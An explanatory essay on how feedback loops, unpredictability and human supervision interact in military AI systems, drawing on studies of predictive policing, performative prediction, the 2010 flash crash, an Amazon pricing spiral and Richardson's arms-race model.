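# Feedback loops, unpredictability and human control in military AI systems

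## What are military AI systems, feedback loops and human control?

Military AI systems are computer systems that armed forces use for tasks that would otherwise require human perception, judgement or planning. They include more than weapons. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a policy study from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), lists command and control, intelligence, logistics, training, simulation and greater autonomy for drones among their uses.

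One difficulty for systems that help find or attack targets is that their surroundings react to them. Enemies who work out what a sensor detects will hide or fake it. Another country's automated defences may respond within seconds, and the records of one round of strikes may become the data for choosing the next. Engineers call this a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes its surroundings and therefore its own later input. Whether people can control a system in such a loop depends partly on the type of system.

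### Autonomous weapons and decision support

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The Israeli-made Harpy is a deployed example. Its crew launch it towards an area where they expect enemy radars. It circles there until its seeker picks up a matching radar signal, then dives on the source and explodes. The crew choose the area and the kind of target, but not the particular radar. For this reason, Scharre (2016) classes the Harpy as fully autonomous in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security. He classes the HARM, an American anti-radar missile, as semi-autonomous because a person still picks the specific target.

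A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions for a person to decide on. The US military uses one called the Maven Smart System, which runs image-recognition software on satellite and drone images and marks possible targets for analysts to examine. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an introduction from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes this type of system as software that draws an operator's attention to notable objects but cannot respond to them itself.

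Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, distinguish autonomy from intelligence. Autonomy is the latitude a system has in how it reaches its goals, and intelligence is its ability to work out the best way to reach them. A more autonomous system is therefore not necessarily more intelligent. The Harpy has a good deal of autonomy but rather little intelligence, while the reverse is true of a language model that drafts options for a staff officer.

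The definitions remain in dispute. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reported that international discussions use no universally accepted definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds similar disagreement in the American debate. In September 2026, however, a group of government experts meeting under a UN weapons convention adopted a shared description. It covers a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without a human operator intervening.

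That wording leaves the line between weapon and decision support unclear, the legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, which would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. The adopted text requires only that the components operate together. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a possible target, a program may check it, and any of several weapons may strike. These roles can change from one attack to the next, so nobody can say in advance exactly which components make up the weapon. Read literally, the text may even cover a sensor or an analysis program merely because it is capable of contributing.

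The distinction between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems matters less for feedback than for law. An autonomous weapon acts on its surroundings directly, while a decision-support system acts on them through the people who follow its recommendations. In both cases, the system's output can change what its sensors and databases later take in.

### Rule-based and learned software

In rule-based software, programmers write explicit rules, such as one that classifies a signal as a hostile radar if it lies in a certain frequency band and repeats at a certain rate. An engineer can read the rule and predict what the program will do with a given signal. In learned software, which includes the neural networks behind most current AI, developers supply many examples, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. A network trained to recognize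 tanks has no line of code that describes a tank. What it has learned is spread across its internal numbers, and often even its designers cannot interpret them.

Rules do not guarantee good behaviour, however. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lowest of those rates would leave about 2,000 errors. Conditions that look harmless can also cause serious failures. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down. Testing had not caught the problem.

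Learned software adds less familiar kinds of error. Scharre describes an experiment by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune, published in 2015, on neural networks that generally identified objects about as well as people do. The networks also labelled images that look to a human like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. Although the result is over a decade old and is little guide to the error rate of a current model, it still shows that a network's errors can be hard for people to predict. A supervisor can often guess where a tired colleague will make mistakes, but has no such intuition about a network that mistakes static for an animal.

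### Human in, on and out of the loop

People usually describe human involvement with three phrases that refer to a "loop", meaning the machine's cycle of sensing, choosing and acting. This cycle is not a feedback loop, although one can include the other.

With a human in the loop, the machine stops after each step and waits until a person approves the next. With a human on the loop, the machine carries on unless a person interrupts it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can supervise or interrupt the machine while it operates, and people learn afterwards what happened. Scharre gives the example of a thermostat, which runs with the human out of the loop while the owner is away from home. If the owner can watch it and change the setting by phone, the human is on the loop.

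The phrases describe the arrangement between person and machine, not how sophisticated the machine is. A landmine is a very simple weapon, yet no human is in its loop once someone has laid it. The phrases also describe what a person is in a position to do, which may differ from what that person manages to do. When a person must approve the machine's actions, Scharre counts the approval only if the operator has enough information to make an informed decision rather than a pro forma one. He also notes that when a person supervises the machine, some delay is likely between a failure and its correction, because communications lag or because the operator needs time to realize that something is wrong.

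### Damping, amplification, gain and delay

The thermostat also shows damping feedback, the more benign kind. It turns the heating on when the room cools and off when the room warms. Each response counteracts the change that triggered it, so the temperature stays near the chosen value. A great deal of engineering relies on this kind of feedback.

The other kind is amplifying feedback, which can occur when a microphone is near its own loudspeaker. The microphone picks up a faint sound, the amplifier makes it louder, the loudspeaker plays it, and the microphone picks it up again, louder than before. Within moments the sound becomes a howl, which grows until the amplifier reaches its limit or somebody interrupts the loop.

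What decides between a howl and silence is the loop gain, the factor by which a change is multiplied in one trip round the loop. How fast things happen depends on the delay, the time that one trip takes. The arithmetic fits on a line:

*change after a given time = starting change × gain^(time ÷ delay)*

With a gain of 1.2 and a delay of half a second, a disturbance makes twenty trips around the loop in ten seconds and grows about 38-fold (1.2^20 ≈ 38). With a gain of 0.8, it shrinks to about a hundredth of its original size in the same time. If the gain is 1.2 but each trip takes a minute, the 38-fold growth takes twenty minutes, which leaves time for someone to notice and reach the volume control. In real loops, gain can vary from one trip to the next and growth runs into limits, but the formula shows why a modest gain can be dangerous in a fast loop.

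Delay can also make a damping loop unstable. If the radiator stays hot long after the thermostat has turned it off, the room gets too warm. If each error is a fifth larger than the last and in the opposite direction, a room that starts one degree too cold becomes 1.2 degrees too warm, then 1.44 degrees too cold. The swings widen even though the thermostat responds in the right direction each time.

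Loop gain depends on the whole arrangement. Testing the microphone and the loudspeaker separately would produce no howl, and moving the microphone a few steps away can end the howl without any change to either device. Similarly, Spazian and colleagues say that hidden interactions inside a weapon system, or between it and other systems, can create feedback loops and other unintended effects, and that these may be more likely where the system relies on machine learning. This is an expert judgement, drawn from a summary of earlier UNIDIR studies, about what can happen, and it doesn't measure how often it does.

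### Reliability, predictability and understandability

People tend to confuse reliability, predictability and understandability, but they need to distinguish them before they can say what control requires. Reliability is how often a system performs its task without failure under stated conditions. Predictability is how well people can foresee what the system will do when and where it is used. Understandability is how well they can grasp why it behaves as it does.

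A system can be reliable without being predictable, and vice versa. A sensor that always fails in fog is unreliable in those conditions but quite predictable, and a crew who know about the fault can leave the sensor behind on foggy days. An image classifier that is right 99 times in 100 is reliable by many standards, but its users may have no idea which image it will get wrong, or why.

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a UNIDIR study of predictability and understandability in military AI, distinguishes technical from operational unpredictability. A system is technically unpredictable when people cannot tell in advance when or how it will err. Operational unpredictability remains even when the system works properly, because nobody can foresee what it will encounter and therefore what it will do. For example, a drone that maps tunnels on its own may have flown without a fault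 in every trial, but soldiers who send it into an unknown tunnel still cannot say which way it will turn, because that depends on walls they have never seen.

Better engineering can reduce technical unpredictability, though perhaps not eliminate it. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a later study of data problems in military systems, concludes that autonomous systems will inevitably suffer failures that cannot be anticipated individually. Much operational unpredictability, by contrast, is inherent in what the systems are meant to do, because a machine that can handle situations its users did not foresee will also act in ways they did not foresee.

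Researchers disagree about how far military AI systems should be called unpredictable. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of large language models in military decision-making, calls their outputs inherently unpredictable, though it adds that thorough evaluation can reduce the problem. Scharre regards the label as a common misunderstanding when people apply it to complex autonomous systems in general. He argues that such a system may behave predictably and safely under most conditions, but that nobody can verify its behaviour under all of them. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Scharre was writing in 2016, largely about systems with narrow tasks, and a model that produces free text can surprise its users in far more ways. But his account is more useful to a commander, who has to know under which conditions a system is safe. Those conditions also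 change, since predictability and understandability, according to Spazian and colleagues, are not static and depend on the user and the environment as well as on the machine.

### Two components of control

According to Scharre, an operator needs two abilities to control a system effectively. The first is accurately predicting how the system will behave in the environment where it is being used, including its limits and the conditions under which it will fail. This makes failure less likely because people can keep the system out of situations it cannot handle. The second is taking corrective action when the system does not behave as intended, which limits the damage if it still fails.

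The most important failure for a weapon is what the US Defense Department calls an unintended engagement, the use of force against people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack. Its severity depends on what Scharre calls damage potential, the harm a malfunctioning system could do before someone corrects it. He says this depends on the weapon's destructive power, attack speed, ammunition supply and geographic reach, and on the time until correction. A Harpy that attacks the wrong radar destroys itself in the process, but a reusable drone with the same fault could go on to attack other wrong targets, in the worst case until its ammunition ran out. Because identical systems run identical software, a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all of them, so a military has to consider the total damage potential of every copy in operation.

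The ability to predict a system's behavior and the ability to correct it can partly substitute for each other. Nobody can interrupt a munition like the Harpy, so its users rely almost entirely on prediction, which they can do only because the weapon is simple and its range of targets is narrow. A more complicated system is harder to predict, so its users rely more on correction.

Diplomats and campaigners often discuss these issues as "meaningful human control", a proposed standard that would require people to have real, informed influence over the use of force. They disagree about what the standard should contain. Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law and policy, treats sufficient understanding of the system as one crucial way to keep such control, because without it people can't predict what the system will do.

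Feedback complicates Scharre's first ability, which refers to "the environment in which it is being used". If the environment stays the same while the system works, an operator can study it beforehand and match the system to it. If the environment reacts, the operator has to foresee the system's first action, the response of an enemy or another machine, the system's answer to that response, and so on. Results from trials in a calm setting may no longer apply once the system has acted.

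Feedback also makes correction harder. In a loop with a gain above 1, the harm grows while a supervisor is trying to understand it, and a short delay can leave no useful time to act. Even a timely order to stop changes the surroundings, and an opponent may respond to that change. Control depends on prediction and correction, so the central question about military AI systems of this kind is what happens to both when the setting reacts to the system.

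## How can an algorithm's output distort what it sees next?

A single automated system can create a feedback loop if its output affects which data people collect, how they label those data, or how an enemy behaves. Such loops usually take days or months, because aircraft have to fly, analysts have to write up results and developers have to retrain the software. That leaves people more time to step in than a loop between machines would. But they first have to notice the problem, and the loop has distorted the data they would normally check.

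### Surveillance that follows past detections

Suppose an army watches two districts with a single drone. Enemy activity is the same in both, but the records happen to start with six detections in the first and four in the second. Each day, software sends the drone to the district with more recorded detections, and the drone makes one detection wherever it flies.

On the first day it flies to the first district, where the count rises to seven. That is still more than four, so it flies there again each day. After ten days the record stands at 16 to 4. The first district's share of detections has risen from 60% to 80%, although nothing in either district has changed. After 100 days the record would stand at 106 to 4, a share of 96%.

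Every entry in that record may be accurate, but the counts depend on how often the drone flew as well as on enemy activity, so it is a mistake to treat them as a measure of activity alone. An analyst who looked up the flights would find ten flights and ten detections in the first district over the ten days, and no flights in the second. The detection rate is therefore one per flight in the first district and unknown in the second. A single flight to the second district would show that the rates are equal, but the software never orders one.

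The first district's lead grows by one detection a day, rather than multiplying as microphone feedback does, but nothing in the loop reduces it. Deleting old records would not help, because the second district's four detections are among the oldest and would disappear while new ones kept arriving from the first. The numbers would be the same even if the detections were wrong, for example if the sensor mistook a tractor for a military vehicle once a day.

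*Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024), a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes a military version of this problem. A data set may correctly show where forces have targeted terrorist cells in a region. But if those forces targeted some places or groups more often because they watched them more closely, the data set will reflect that too.

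### The urn model of predictive policing

The most detailed analysis of this loop, *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), models software that uses crime records to decide where to send police officers. It represents the records as an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends an officer to the neighbourhood of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. A neighbourhood with more past records therefore tends to get more visits, but the other always has some chance of a visit, unlike the second district in the drone example.

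If the two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, the long-run share of red balls is random, and its probabilities depend only on how many balls of each colour the urn starts with. With six red and four black balls, the long-run red share is 60% on average, and black has about a one in four chance of ending up in the majority. The records never show that the crime rates are equal, however long the patrols continue.

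Unequal crime rates produce a more extreme result. Suppose police discover a crime on 10% of visits to one neighbourhood and 11% of visits to the other. Patrols allocated in proportion to crime would go to the second neighbourhood about 52% of the time, but in the urn its share tends to 100%. The chance of adding a ball for a neighbourhood is its share of the urn multiplied by its crime rate, so the neighbourhood with the higher rate gains share, receives more visits and adds still more balls.

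Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations with data from Oakland, California, which Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled for an earlier study of PredPol, a commercial policing program. For the two areas with the most recorded incidents, the urn started with 609 balls for the first and 379 for the second. Estimates of drug use implied 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, so patrols in proportion to crime would go to the first area 56.7% of the time. The urn instead converged on sending every patrol there. In 300 simulated years with PredPol's own prediction model, the share of patrols varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right level. These results show what the software would do under the model's assumptions, not what police in Oakland did.

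They propose discarding some records before the software receives them. If patrols go to one neighbourhood 90% of the time, the police discard 90% of the records of crimes they discover there and only 10% of those from the other. The chance that a day produces a usable record is then the crime rate times 0.9 × 0.1 in the first neighbourhood and 0.1 × 0.9 in the second, so the difference in patrols cancels out. In the simulations, this brought both the urn and PredPol close to the true shares, although PredPol's predictions remained noisy. The method needs no access to the program's internal workings.

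The correction would not work for the drone, however, because the drone always goes to the first district. The correction would discard every new record from there, and there would be no records from the second district to replace them. It works only if every area has some chance of a visit and someone knows what that chance was.

Information from outside the loop also reduces the distortion. Residents report crimes whether or not the software has sent an officer to their street. If reports and discoveries count equally, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive puts the first Oakland area's long-run share at about 60%. The correct share is 56.7%, and discoveries alone would lead to 100%. The calculation assumes that residents report crimes, and officers discover them, at rates that match the true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies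 by area and type of crime, and say that their corrections might fail in that case.

### Strike records and approvals as training labels

Developers of machine-learning software also need labels, which record the right answer for each example. A military could take these from operators' decisions or from assessments after strikes. In both cases, the system's earlier recommendations determine which examples get a label.

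Suppose a decision-support system recommends 100 targets, of which 80 are valid. Operators catch five of the 20 mistakes and approve the other 95 recommendations. If the developers treat approval as proof that a target was valid, they will calculate the system's accuracy as 95% when it is actually 80%. The 15 missed mistakes will also enter the next training set as examples of valid targets. The retrained system is then more likely to recommend similar people or objects, and operators who have seen such cases approved before may be less likely to object.

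Approvals are even weaker evidence that the algorithm was right when operators show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. A strike assessment can be better evidence, but only if it establishes who or what was there. An analyst who sees a burnt-out truck in a drone image learns that the weapon hit the truck, but may learn nothing about the driver.

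In *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems*, a post on an International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) blog, Bode and Bhila (2024) describe several ways a system's biased output can affect its later input. Bias can re-enter a system when people interpret its output and give feedback. If nobody finds the errors in a review after use, the biased outputs become data for later decisions. Bode and Bhila also cite research which found that people can pick up a system's bias and repeat it after they stop using the system. Replacing the software might therefore not end the loop, because its former users could pass on the bias when they label data for the next version.

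Missing labels are a problem even if the existing ones are correct. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and statisticians call such data selective labels. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) show that retraining on such data can make software worse. In their simplest example, every case is actually positive, and the software gives some weight to a feature that only a tenth of the cases have. With labels for all cases, retraining would set that weight to zero, the lowest value allowed. But the software selects only the cases with the feature, and since these all turn out positive, retraining pushes the weight to the highest value allowed. This happens even though the population does not react to the software.

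One proposed method is a cautious form of retraining that assumes the worst plausible labels for the cases nobody checked. In a lending simulation, its results came close to those of retraining with every label. The method requires upper and lower limits on how likely an unchecked case is to be positive, and its guarantee improves as these limits narrow. A bank can estimate the limits from its lending history, but an army that has just arrived in an unfamiliar region may have little data to estimate them from.

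### Enemies who change their behaviour

The people a targeting system looks for have strong reasons to stop matching its description. Suppose 100 trucks cross a valley at night each week, 80 with fighters and 20 with traders. A system that flags every truck is right 80% of the time. After several strikes, most of the fighters switch to motorcycles and only ten of their trucks remain, while the traders, who have goods to carry, keep driving. The system now flags 30 trucks a week, of which ten carry fighters, so its accuracy has fallen to 33% even though the sensor and software work as before.

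Engineers call a difference between the conditions of training and those of use a distribution shift. In this case, the strikes caused it. The feedback is damping in one respect, since more strikes mean fewer fighters in trucks. But it does not reduce the number of wrongly flagged traders, and it removes the valid targets that made the rule look accurate.

Retraining on well-checked labels would eventually teach the system to flag motorcycles, and the fighters could then change again. They might also try to influence what the system learns. Puscas, in *AI and International Security*, a UNIDIR report, lists attacks that derail a system's learning among the security risks of AI. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, describe how an opponent who studies a classifier can flood it with false alarms while making real attacks harder to detect,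 a danger they say is greater for more adaptable classifiers. Their example comes from computer network defence, but it points to a general dilemma. If a military updates its system slowly, enemies can exploit outdated patterns, but if it updates quickly from battlefield data, enemies have more chances to plant false ones.

A commentary in War on the Rocks predicts that the contest between people who fool machine learning and people who defend it will continue, because the vulnerabilities are inherent in the technology. It adds that an adversary could deceive logistics software that predicts what supplies an army will need, so systems that don't choose targets are vulnerable too.

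### When does retraining settle down?

The truck and drone examples are part of a wider class of problems that researchers call performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a mathematical theory of models whose use changes the data they are meant to predict. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the distribution of data, meaning which cases occur and how often, is fixed. In this theory, the distribution depends on the model. D(θ) is the distribution that results from using a model defined by the numbers θ.

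A developer who keeps retraining finds the best model for D(θ), puts it into use, collects data from the new distribution and starts again. The process settles if it reaches a model that is the best one for the data it produces itself, because retraining then returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. They prove that retraining converges on a single stable model if

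*ε < γ/β*

Here ε measures how sensitive the surroundings are to the model. A change of one unit in θ moves the distribution by at most ε, measured by how much probability has to move and how far. γ and β describe the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, so a high γ means that the data firmly determine the best model. β is a maximum for how fast the gradient of the loss changes as the data or the model change. Training uses this gradient to work out which way to adjust the model.

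The condition can be read as a limit on loop gain, the factor by which each round of retraining multiplies the difference between two possible starting models. That factor is at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, the difference shrinks toward zero with repeated retraining, and the choice of starting model stops affecting the result. If it is 1 or more, retraining may still settle but is no longer guaranteed to, and Perdomo and colleagues show that for any values of γ and β there are cases in which it does not.

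They illustrate the theory with a biased coin. Suppose the true link between a feature and the outcome has a strength of 0.2, and the model's estimate of that strength adds a fifth of its value to the link. A developer who starts with an estimate of zero gets 0.2 after the first retraining, then 0.24, then 0.248, and ends up at 0.25. The final model is correct about the world it has helped to create, but its estimate is a quarter higher than the link would be without it. An estimate of about 0.33 would have the lowest possible error, because a stronger prediction makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. A stable model can therefore be wrong about the original situation, like the rule that controls the drone, which is perfectly stable because every new record confirms it.

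Another of their examples resembles the trucks. The outcome is 0 whenever the model's prediction is at least one half, and 1 whenever it is lower. Fighters would behave this way if they abandoned a road as soon as an army expected them there and returned once it stopped expecting them. The developer predicts 1, observes 0, retrains the model to predict 0, observes 1, and alternates forever. No stable model exists, because a tiny change in the prediction near one half completely changes the behaviour.

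Farina and Perdomo argue in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) that such jumps are common. They call the theory's original limits on a model's influence "patently false in practice", since the data change abruptly whenever people act on a prediction only above some threshold. A doctor who treats every patient above a certain risk score is one example, and a commander who strikes above a certain confidence score would be another.

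Choosing at random among several models gets around the problem. In the road example, an army could choose with equal probability between a model that predicts slightly more than one half and one that predicts slightly less. The fighters would then be on the road about half the time, and no single model would do much better on the resulting data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning procedures reaches a stable result however the surroundings respond. Farina and Perdomo's new method needs far fewer deployments to reach one, which matters to an organization that can replace its model only a few dozen times a year. But stability means only that no fixed model would have had a lower error on the same data. The data may still be unrepresentative, and the errors may still be frequent.

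Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, offers a more optimistic result. If outcomes depend at least partly on something the model does not influence, retraining can recover it even when the feedback is strong. For instance, let the average outcome equal this stable signal plus twice the model's prediction. Ordinary retraining then roughly doubles the prediction every round without limit. If the developer adds a penalty on large predictions, each new prediction becomes

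*(signal + 2 × previous prediction) ÷ (1 + penalty)*

With a penalty of 4, the predictions settle at a third of the signal, so they are all too small but still rank the cases correctly. But the proof assumes that every kind of case continues to appear in the data, and in the drone example the second district stops appearing. Hardt also shows that a developer can calculate the strength of the feedback from three successive models. That could be a useful check, but it does not work by itself if the surroundings are also changing for other reasons, as they generally are in a war.

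The basic theory of performative prediction fits war poorly in two ways. First, it treats the surroundings as reacting to each model as if it were the first, according to *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) that also discusses extensions with memory. An enemy remembers earlier models. Second, as *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out, the theory assumes that people respond smoothly and does not model what they want. This is convenient when nobody knows the aims of millions of loan applicants, but an enemy's main aim is often known to be making the system fail.

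### What is known about military systems?

Some links in these loops are publicly documented. Bode and Bhila report that the US military set up Project Maven, the programme behind the Maven Smart System, initially to help label data for the campaign against the Islamic State. This confirms that a military has turned material from a particular conflict into training data for software that identifies objects and people, but not that the software's outputs later skewed those data.

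There is much less evidence for a complete loop. Bode and Bhila's example of a system that keeps flagging people of a certain appearance from one neighbourhood is hypothetical. Blanchard and Bruun warn that data from previous conflicts could perpetuate "cycles of suspicion" against particular ethnic or religious groups, but they call the humanitarian effects of bias in military AI relatively underexplored. Neither paper describes a case in which anyone traced a military system's recommendations into its later data and measured the effect. SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* says that a system with amplifying feedback may adopt the preferences of individual users. That report draws on a February 2025 workshop where experts worked through hypothetical cases. The workshop's SIPRI organizers, Bruun and Bo (2025), say in *Constant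 care must be taken to address bias in military AI* that policy debates rarely examine in depth how bias leads to harm.

This lack of cases is only weak evidence that the loops are rare. Bode and Bhila note that there is no transparency about military data sets, so an outsider could hardly detect a loop in one. UNIDIR adds that the harsh and adversarial conditions of conflict make suitable data hard to collect, which suggests that militaries may have few independent records to compare with a system's output. The mechanism is simple and follows from ordinary assumptions, but we do not know how often militaries retrain on their systems' own results, or how much other information they add when they do.

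That other information largely determines whether a loop corrects itself. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a way to quantify its effect. When the data depend only partly on the model, the upper bound on loop gain is multiplied by 1 − α, where α is the degree to which the data are independent of the model. If α is one half, retraining still settles even when the surroundings are twice as sensitive to the model as the original condition allowed.

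War does supply some independent evidence. An ambush in the second district would reveal enemy activity there even if no drone were watching, much as a resident's call reveals a crime where there is no patrol. Intercepted messages and informants can do the same, unless commanders have also concentrated those on the first district. But such evidence is better at exposing missed threats than false ones. Fighters whom the system overlooked may reveal themselves by attacking, but a trader whom it wrongly flagged does nothing that would reveal the mistake. Somebody has to investigate to find it, and after a strike the evidence may be gone.

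An army can also create independent evidence by sending the drone to places that the software ranks low. If the drone spent two of the ten days over the second district, the record would stand at 14 to 6, and the first district's share would still rise from 60% to 70%. The extra flights therefore help only if analysts count flights as well as detections. They would then find one detection per flight in both districts and so have no reason to prefer the first.

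## What happens when automated systems react to one another?

A feedback loop can also form between two automated systems when each takes the other's output as its input. In 2011 two Amazon booksellers, profnath and bordeebook, created such a loop by accident. Both offered a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a biology book from 1992, and let software set the price. The biologist Michael Eisen (2011) wrote in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that when a member of his laboratory went to buy a copy, used ones started at $35.54 and new ones at $1,730,045.91.

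The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) sets out the two rules, which Eisen worked out by watching the listings. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Each daily round therefore multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268, a rise of almost 27%. Ten rounds after the price of $1.73 million, bordeebook's copy peaked at $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's program followed with $134.97.

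Each seller's pricing rule made sense on its own. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its only rival. Bordeebook had excellent ratings, so it could charge more. It may not have had a copy of the book, according to a guess by Eisen that Chiodo and Müller (2025) repeat in *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*. If somebody ordered one, it could buy profnath's copy and keep the difference.

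Profnath's program always undercut bordeebook's price, but prices kept spiralling upward because each round of repricing multiplied them by the product of the two sellers' multipliers (the loop gain). Any bordeebook markup above about 0.17% would have outweighed the undercut and made prices climb. Neither rule included the $35.54 price of used copies, which might have held prices down.

Some of these loops persist without growing. *Never mind killer robots* (Yasseri, 2017) recounts how Yasseri and colleagues found pairs of Wikipedia editing programs that had undone each other's changes for several years. Each reversal was about as large as the one before, so the gain was roughly 1 and nobody noticed the conflict.

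### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The stock market's "flash crash" involved many more programs and much more money. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reproduces the official account by two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, on a day when prices were already volatile and buyers scarce, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

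High-frequency traders, firms whose software trades rapidly and rarely holds anything for long, were among the first buyers. About ten minutes later they began selling heavily to reduce their holdings, according to The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010). This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The high-frequency traders also passed contracts back and forth among themselves, which added to the volume but brought in few real buyers.

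A simplified calculation shows how the volume rule could make the program's sales keep growing. Suppose each contract the fund sells changes hands *k* times within a minute. Each contract sold then adds *k* to the volume, and the program sells 0.09 × *k* more contracts in the next minute. If *k* is above about 11, the program's own sales are enough to keep increasing its selling. In reality, falling prices also lead others to sell.

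By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no sale could go through. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), credits the pause with giving traders time to place the orders that led to a rally.

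The E-mini rose 6.4% in the next 23 minutes. The fund's program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The program followed the same rule during both the fall and the recovery, which suggests that the fall depended on how others were reacting as well as on the fund's sales. The disturbance also spread, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

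### Did fast traders cause the crash?

The regulators' account drew wide criticism, and the exchange itself disputed it (Fortune, 2016). Researchers even disagreed about how many of the fund's orders were the kind that executes immediately. Nanex, a market data company, argued that none were, while a study by Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half were.

Using records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before, Kirilenko and his co-authors concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by taking the last contracts available at a given price before slower traders could. On the three earlier days, these firms accounted for about 34% of purchases that took up a waiting offer, but 58% of the last 100 contracts bought before the price rose. This speeds up price changes by milliseconds in a calm market, but when prices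 are falling, the same practice on the selling side adds to the fall.

The later journal version of *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, found that high-frequency traders did not significantly change their trading pattern as prices fell. They also could not have absorbed the fund's sales. Together with the slower market makers, who also buy and resell within the day, they never held more than 6,000 contracts net, and the fund's order was for 75,000. This partly clears the high-frequency traders of blame, but it is not reassuring about automated systems, because software that had worked acceptably for three days made a crash worse on the fourth without any change in how it traded.

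A London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, was also trying to push the price down that day, using software to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel. These orders made up 20–29% of all sell orders in the E-mini market, and he admitted contributing to the imbalance between sellers and buyers, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). He cancelled them at 2:40, but the price kept falling for five more minutes. Once a loop has a gain above 1, removing what started it does not stop it. This is one reason it is so hard to settle who caused the crash.

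### Richardson's arms-race equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His best-known model describes two hostile countries with arms levels *x* and *y*:

*rate of change of x = ky − ax + g*

*rate of change of y = lx − by + h*

The numbers *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The numbers *a* and *b* measure what Richardson called fatigue, or how much a country's own arms hold back further growth. Grievances, *g* and *h*, raise or lower arms regardless of their current level.

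The countries return to a balance after a disturbance if

*ab > kl*

This condition is another limit on loop gain. Suppose the first country adds one unit of arms and keeps it. The second country then builds up until its extra fatigue matches its extra fear, which takes *l/b* units. The first country reacts to those units with a buildup *k/a* times as large, so one trip round the loop multiplies the change by *kl/ab*. The condition requires this gain to be below 1. If *a* and *b* are 1, *k* and *l* are 0.8, and both grievances are 10, the gain is 0.64 and both countries settle at an arms level of 50. If *k* and *l* are 1.2 instead, the gain is 1.44 and arms grow without limit.

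Adding a country can make an arms race unstable even when every pair of countries is stable, as Smith (2020) notes in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*. Suppose three countries each have a fatigue of 1 and react to each of the others with a strength of 0.6. Any two on their own have a gain of 0.36, so the pair is stable. With all three, each country reacts to two rivals with a combined strength of 1.2, which exceeds its fatigue, and the race escalates without limit.

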